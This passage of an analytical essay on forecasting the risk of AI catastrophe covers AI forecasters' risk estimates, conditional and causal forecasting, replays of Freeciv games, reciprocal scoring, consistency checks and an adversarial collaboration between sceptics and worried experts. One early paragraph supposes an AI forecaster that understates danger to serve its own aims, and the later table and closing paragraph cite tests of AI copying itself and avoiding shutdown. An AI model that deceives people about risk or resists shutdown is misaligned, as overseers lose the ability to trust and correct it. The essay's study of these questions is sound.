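In Kauk's data, more expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates. A typical model's estimate rose from 7% at the lowest prices to about 13% at the highest. Newer models, however, did not give higher estimates than older ones. The higher estimates might reflect knowledge about AI that people lack, if more capable models are better at assessing what systems like them can do. Or these models might just have absorbed more of what worried people write. Kauk does not settle which explanation is right.

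A model might also have a reason to mislead. If its aims conflicted with people's, it could benefit from understating the danger while forecasting elections and interest rates honestly. A good record on ordinary questions wouldn't reveal that motive. AIRO's figures are higher than the human experts', so they don't look meant to reassure. But a low estimate from a model should be less reassuring than the same estimate from a person with the same record.

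More direct evidence that AI forecasters share people's bias about AI progress comes from Alexander, who says that the best human and AI forecasters alike have underestimated it every year. AIRO gives a rough idea of how much this bias might affect risk estimates. Its models forecast the best AI system's score on the capability index six months later, then forecast the risks again assuming faster progress. When each model assumed a score at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, its probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a typical factor of 1.42. Multiplying the median probability of 0.47% by this factor gives about 0.67%.

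However, this correction depends on the models' answers to conditional questions, which are about how likely one thing is if another happens. Alexander reports that the institute tested AI systems on these about a year before he wrote, and that they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. They seemed not to fully grasp the concept. The experts he consulted think AI systems are still worse at this than top superforecasters, but expect gradual improvement. The institute is preparing a better test.

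Even a perfect conditional forecast may not show a government what effect a policy would have. In Alexander's example, a bad economy might help the Democrats win and then continue, so their victory would predict a bad economy without causing it. Similarly, if governments mostly regulate AI after alarming accidents, and such accidents are a sign of danger, then regulation could predict a higher risk even if it always halves that risk.

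| | Chance of this | Chance of regulation | Catastrophe if regulated | Catastrophe if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming accidents | 20% | 80% | 10% | 20% |
| No such accidents | 80% | 10% | 0.5% | 1% |

Across both rows, the chance of catastrophe is 6.8% if governments regulate and 2% if they don't. Both forecasts are correct, but a minister who read them as the effect of regulation would conclude that it more than triples the risk. To see the real effect, we have to compare cases with the same accident history. Alexander suggests that AI forecasters could do this for many factors at once. A machine could make a forecast for each of the 1,024 combinations of ten yes-or-no factors, which is far too many to ask a person about.

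### Replaying a game

Such causal forecasts are hard to check in the real world, because only one of the two policies gets tried. According to Alexander, the institute addresses this by having AI systems forecast games of Freeciv, a free clone of the strategy game *Civilization*. Researchers can save a game, ask for the probability of a later event, and then play on from the same position many times. They can also change only one thing in the saved game and see how the results differ.

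Replaying would let researchers check a *single* probability. Suppose a model assigns a 1% chance to a civilisation being wiped out within fifty turns. If it is wiped out in 300 of 10,000 replays, the true chance is almost certainly between 2.7% and 3.3%, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about three. Researchers don't have to decide which other forecasts to group it with, and errors in opposite directions can't cancel out, as Ana's did when she gave every event a 30% chance.

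If models did well, we would know that they can estimate small probabilities in a complicated situation and distinguish what an action causes from what merely accompanies it. The results would also show how much less accurate models are on conditional and causal questions than on ordinary ones. Alexander thinks this gap might be similar in the game and in the real world, even though the real world is harder to forecast overall. That is plausible if the gap comes from misunderstanding the question, as it seems to have in the institute's earlier test, but less so if conditional questions about the real world are hard because nobody knows which factors matter.

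Success at forecasting Freeciv games wouldn't show that a model can estimate the risk of extinction from AI. The game has fixed rules, which a model can learn from the manual or from earlier games. Much of the disagreement about extinction is over how AI systems work, such as whether training a system to be helpful gives it aims that stay safe as it becomes more capable. Researchers could make the game a better analogy by changing some rules without telling the forecaster, though they could only make changes they had thought of.

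A failure would be easier to interpret than a success. If a model can't distinguish a 1% chance of ruin from a 0.1% chance in a world whose rules it can look up, we have little reason to think it can do so for the risk from AI.

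## Testing an estimate without waiting for the outcome

Researchers can check a single probability in a saved game by replaying the game, but they can't replay this century to check an estimate of extinction risk. They can still test some of what that estimate depends on. Two premises of the calibration argument need the most support: that a forecaster's extinction estimate comes from the same method as her scored forecasts, and that this method stays calibrated for small probabilities, long horizons and AI.

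| Test | What goes in | What comes out | What it could support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal scoring | her prediction of another skilled team's median | a score within weeks | she worked as carefully as she does on scored questions |
| Coherence checks | her probabilities for related events | any contradictions among them | she used a consistent method |
| Nearer questions | her estimate now, and what it would become if certain events happened | a revised estimate within a few years | her method works for AI |
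| Stated reasons | the evidence and arguments behind her number | something readers can judge for themselves | she used the same method as before |

### Predicting other forecasters

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to reward forecasts that nobody can check. The organiser recruits people with strong records and splits them into teams that can't communicate. The closer a forecaster comes to the other team's median, the more money she wins. Scoring an extinction forecast against the outcome would reward her for saying zero. Under this method, she gains from saying zero only if she expects the other team to say it too.

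It isn't obvious why rewarding forecasters for matching each other should lead them to the truth. In the paper's example, Anna, Bob and Charlie forecast how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. Each can say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win only if all three match. Agreement on any of the three answers is stable, because nobody gains by changing alone. To single out the careful answer, the paper assumes that Anna always does the modelling, that the others know someone does, and that everyone expects careful people to reach the same answer.

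Karger and colleagues tested the method on 1,284 people, who forecast ten quantities such as oil prices, temperatures and Covid cases about four weeks ahead. They offered one group prizes for accuracy, a second group prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters, and a third group prizes awarded at random. The median error scores, where lower is better, were −0.53, −0.52 and −0.34 respectively. Rewarding people for matching superforecasters therefore worked about as well as rewarding them for accuracy. But anyone could look up recent data on these questions, and those data were also the best guide to what a superforecaster would say, whereas no such data exist for extinction.

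In a second study, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of Covid in 2020 and 2021, and how 13 policies would change the total. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. Later research supported some of the ranking, such as the low rank of a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people, but gave less support to the teams' favourite single policy, a three-week stay-at-home order.

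Although the teams agreed, they underestimated the death toll. In August 2020, their combined median forecast for that year was 280,000 deaths, but the total was almost 379,000. They forecast about 110,000 for 2021, but almost 317,000 people had died by the end of September. Seven of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey afterwards said they had sometimes reported forecasts that differed slightly from their beliefs.

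The theory behind reciprocal scoring assumes that each forecaster's research gives her an answer that is right on average, with errors that differ from person to person. If everyone's research is wrong in the same direction, the method can't reveal it. Suppose the evidence supports an extinction estimate of 3%, but a shared mistake leads both teams to 0.4%. The people who say 0.4% will win the prizes, so a forecaster who discovers the mistake still has the best chance of a prize if she says 0.4%, unless she expects the other team to discover it as well.

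Karger and colleagues reply that if the organiser recruits forecasters with strong records, those forecasters have no reason to expect bias from one another. That is reasonable for oil prices, but for AI extinction it assumes that forecasting skill carries over to the new subject, which anyone making the calibration argument has to show. Reciprocal scoring can therefore give forecasters a reason to work hard on an extinction estimate, but it can't show that they are calibrated on the subject.

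Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that scoring forecasters on how well they predict one another's estimates makes those estimates more accurate. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that effort brings a forecaster closer to the truth only if there is evidence to find. They also point out that the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) has published its medians. A participant in a future tournament could predict the other participants' estimates well by adjusting those medians slightly. The range of estimates would then narrow even though no one had learned anything about the risk.

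The XPT rewarded its participants in this way for their long-range forecasts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the participants who best predicted others' views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source, not just AI. If skill at predicting people reflects good judgment in general, this supports the low estimates. But participants' accuracy on the questions that had resolved by 2025 had almost no correlation with their risk estimates, so that measure of skill gives little reason to prefer low estimates to high ones.

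Another possible explanation is that people tend to assume others think as they do. Suppose the median estimate is 1% and two people each expect everyone to agree with them. The one who believes 0.1% is off by 0.9 percentage points, while the one who believes 10% is off by 9. If errors are measured in percentage points, people with low estimates would therefore look better at predicting others' estimates even if they understood other people no better.

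### Checking that estimates fit together

Suppose a forecaster gives a 5% chance of extinction from AI by 2050 and a 3% chance by 2100. These estimates contradict each other because extinction by 2050 is also extinction by 2100, so the probability for 2100 must be at least as high.

A forecaster who puts the chance of extinction at 5% by 2050 but 3% by 2100 would lose money in every case if she bet on both estimates. Suppose tickets pay a dollar if extinction happens by a certain date, and somebody could still collect. She should be willing to buy the 2050 ticket for 5 cents and sell the 2100 ticket for 3 cents. A trader who takes both offers gains 2 cents immediately. If extinction happens by 2050, the two payments cancel. If it happens between 2050 and 2100, the trader gets another dollar. If it doesn't happen by 2100, neither ticket pays.

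Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, use this idea to measure inconsistency in AI forecasters. Their measure is the largest profit that a trader could guarantee in a simulated market that starts at the forecaster's probabilities. If she gives the earlier date a probability a and the later date a smaller probability b, it comes to

−2 ln(√(ab) + √((1 − a)(1 − b)))

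For 5% and 3%, the score is 0.0026. Paleka and colleagues ignore anything under 0.01, which is about the score for giving two rival candidates 50% and 60% chances of winning. Our forecaster would therefore pass unless her 2100 figure fell to about 1.5%. Some tolerance makes sense because a model's answers vary from run to run, but a useful check on extinction estimates would have to be stricter.

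Other checks combine more numbers. If someone sees a 60% chance of AGI by 2070, and a 10% chance of extinction by 2100 if AGI arrives by 2070, her overall estimate of extinction by 2100 must be at least 6% to be coherent. If she has said 2%, at least one of the three numbers has to change, but coherence doesn't determine which.

Consistency among a forecaster's probabilities is some evidence of accuracy, at least for language models. Paleka and colleagues ran ten kinds of consistency check on forecasters built from eight language models, and compared the results with Brier scores on questions that had resolved. One check tests whether the chance of P, multiplied by the chance of Q given P, equals the chance of both. On questions from forecasting sites, inconsistency on this check had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score, so the more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate.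 Other checks were of little use. The simplest tests whether the chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100%, and its correlation was −0.36 on questions written from news articles.

Consistency and accuracy are strongly correlated partly because better models do better on both. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes several of the consistency checks without knowing anything about the subject. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to make them more consistent, the forecasts did better on the targeted checks but didn't reliably become more accurate.

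Even perfect coherence would leave most of the dispute about extinction unresolved. Coherence limits how a forecaster's probabilities relate to one another, and almost any extinction estimate can be part of a coherent set. The median estimates of the XPT's superforecasters and AI experts are both coherent, though their figures for extinction by 2100 differ by a factor of eight. If we divided all the experts' extinction estimates by ten and gave the remaining probability to survival, the result would be just as coherent.

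### Questions that resolve sooner

A forecaster who expects AI to be dangerous should expect some warning signs before an extinction. If two people can agree on an event that would bring their estimates closer together, they can check for it within years instead of waiting most of a century.

The Forecasting Research Institute has looked for such events in two projects. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), it asked AI experts to draw simplified networks of events leading to disaster, with a probability for each step given the ones before. Metaculus now hosts the four questions that the study found most informative about whether AI will reduce the human population to below 5,000 by 2100. The prediction market Manifold also hosts questions from the study, including whether revenue from deep learning will double every two years from 2023 to 2030, and whether an AI catastrophe before 2050 will be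 followed by an insufficient response.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the institute's other project, which brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were worried about AI. Over eight weeks in 2023, the groups read, debated and held video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. They estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.1% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main cause of the disagreement.

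The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for informative events, and the participants made forecasts on the most promising. The table gives group medians for five events that could happen by 2030.

| Event | Its probability: worried, sceptics | Worried group's risk estimate if it happens, if not | Sceptics' risk estimate if it happens, if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown | 25%, 1% | 25%, 22.8% | 1%, 0.1% |
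| Respected alignment researchers change their minds | 20%, 3% | 6%, 32.4% | 0.1%, 0.1% |
| Superforecasters change their minds | 30%, 5% | 28%, 16.7% | 1%, 0.02% |
| Major powers go to war | 11.5%, 2% | 40%, 18.9% | 0.2%, 0.12% |
| AI solves new mathematical problems | 10%, 20% | 20%, 23.8% | 0.12%, 0.1% |

The first event, which concerns tests by METR or a similar group that checks AI systems for dangerous abilities, was the best one for bringing the sides together. Rosenberg and colleagues expected that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. Several events that people often discuss, such as faster US economic growth, would not have moved the median member of either group. AI has since solved some famous mathematical problems, but neither group thought such an ability would reveal much about the risk.

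For each group, one of the most informative events was a change of mind by people it trusted. That makes sense, since those people would presumably have seen new evidence. But it doesn't specify what that evidence would be, and if the trusted people are waiting for one another to change their minds, none of them will.

Bayes' rule shows why even the best question settles so little. Take a sceptic whose numbers match the first row. Her overall estimate must be the average of her two possible later estimates, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is:

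0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × 0.1% = 0.109%

By Bayes' rule,

new odds = old odds × (chance of the finding if a catastrophe will happen ÷ chance of the finding if it won't)

Her numbers imply that those chances are 9.2% and 0.99%, a ratio of 9.3. If METR reports the finding, her odds rise from 0.00109 to 0.0101, and her estimate becomes 1%. If METR hasn't reported it by 2030, the ratio is 0.908/0.990, or 0.92, and her estimate falls to 0.1%. She considers this second, much smaller update 99% likely.

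The same averaging limits how much a sceptic can expect her estimate to rise. Rosenberg and colleagues note that someone whose estimate is 0.1% can't consistently believe there is more than a 10% chance that it will later exceed 1%. If she did, the average of her possible later estimates would already be above 0.1%, and she should raise her estimate today.

For a worried participant with the first row's numbers, the ratio is only 1.1, because he would think the finding about as likely if a catastrophe will happen (27%) as if it won't (24%). The finding would therefore be almost no evidence of catastrophe for him, but nine-to-one evidence for the sceptic. So the two sides disagree about what the evidence would mean as well as about whether it will appear. *All forecasting is conditional forecasting* suggests that the method is also limited because people who disagree often break the problem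 into different parts.

The groups gave much closer answers when asked about a longer period. Both thought AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental tasks by 2100 (90% for the median sceptic and 88% for the median worried participant). The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives miserable within the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40%. But the median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

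Some of the remaining disagreement was about how to reason. The worried participants gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments help anyone predict the future. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* proposes checking whether the same difference appears in debates on other subjects, and whether people who trust such arguments forecast better or worse. This check could help the calibration argument more than another hundred election questions would, because extinction estimates rest largely on such arguments.

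### Reasons and numbers

Readers who can assess the reasons for an estimate depend less on the forecaster's record. They can also check whether the estimate rests on the same kind of evidence as the forecaster's past successes. A government should probably use a 3% estimate based on counts of asteroid impacts differently from a 3% estimate based on a chain of arguments about future AI systems.

The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser divide confidence in an estimate into three parts: how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable opinions range, and how much the estimate would change in response to new information. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI extinction estimates do poorly on the first two. The adversarial collaboration supports them on the second, since well-informed people who understood one another's arguments still gave final estimates of 0.12%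 and 20%. Its conditional forecasts also measure the third. If an estimate is likely to change a lot within a few years, a government has more reason to delay a costly decision that it could still make later.

A range can express some kinds of uncertainty better than one number. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* uses the example of a die that you know has a star on at least one side and at most four. The chance of rolling a star is then between 1/6 and 4/6. CSET argues that uncertainty about AI risk comes mostly from this kind of ignorance rather than from randomness, so measures of what we know and of what is possible may serve decision-makers better than a single probability.

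Narayanan and Kapoor think governments most need reasons for a policy when it would hurt some people more than others. Restricting the open release of AI models, for example, would hurt the companies and users who benefit from open models. So they want forecasters to publish their evidence and methods, and they praise the XPT for doing so. But they found that its participants' reasons were mostly speculation, such as that an AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

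A forecaster who publishes reasons still needs to give a number. Lina Khan, as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described her view of AI as optimistic because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this to show how differently people interpret the same number, and they say 15% is about a thousand times more than they would call optimistic. If Khan had said only "optimistic", nobody would have noticed the difference. "Negligible" and "serious" can also hide such differences, because they can describe almost any probability, and no later event can clearly contradict them.

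Numbers also let us hold forecasters to what their view of AI implies in the near term. The worried group gave a 25% chance that testers would find AI able to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and the sceptics gave 1%. If testers find this by then, the result will favour the worried group's forecast by 25 to 1, and if they don't, it will favour the sceptics' by about 1.3 to 1. The institute leaves open how far we should then trust the more accurate group's estimate for 2100.
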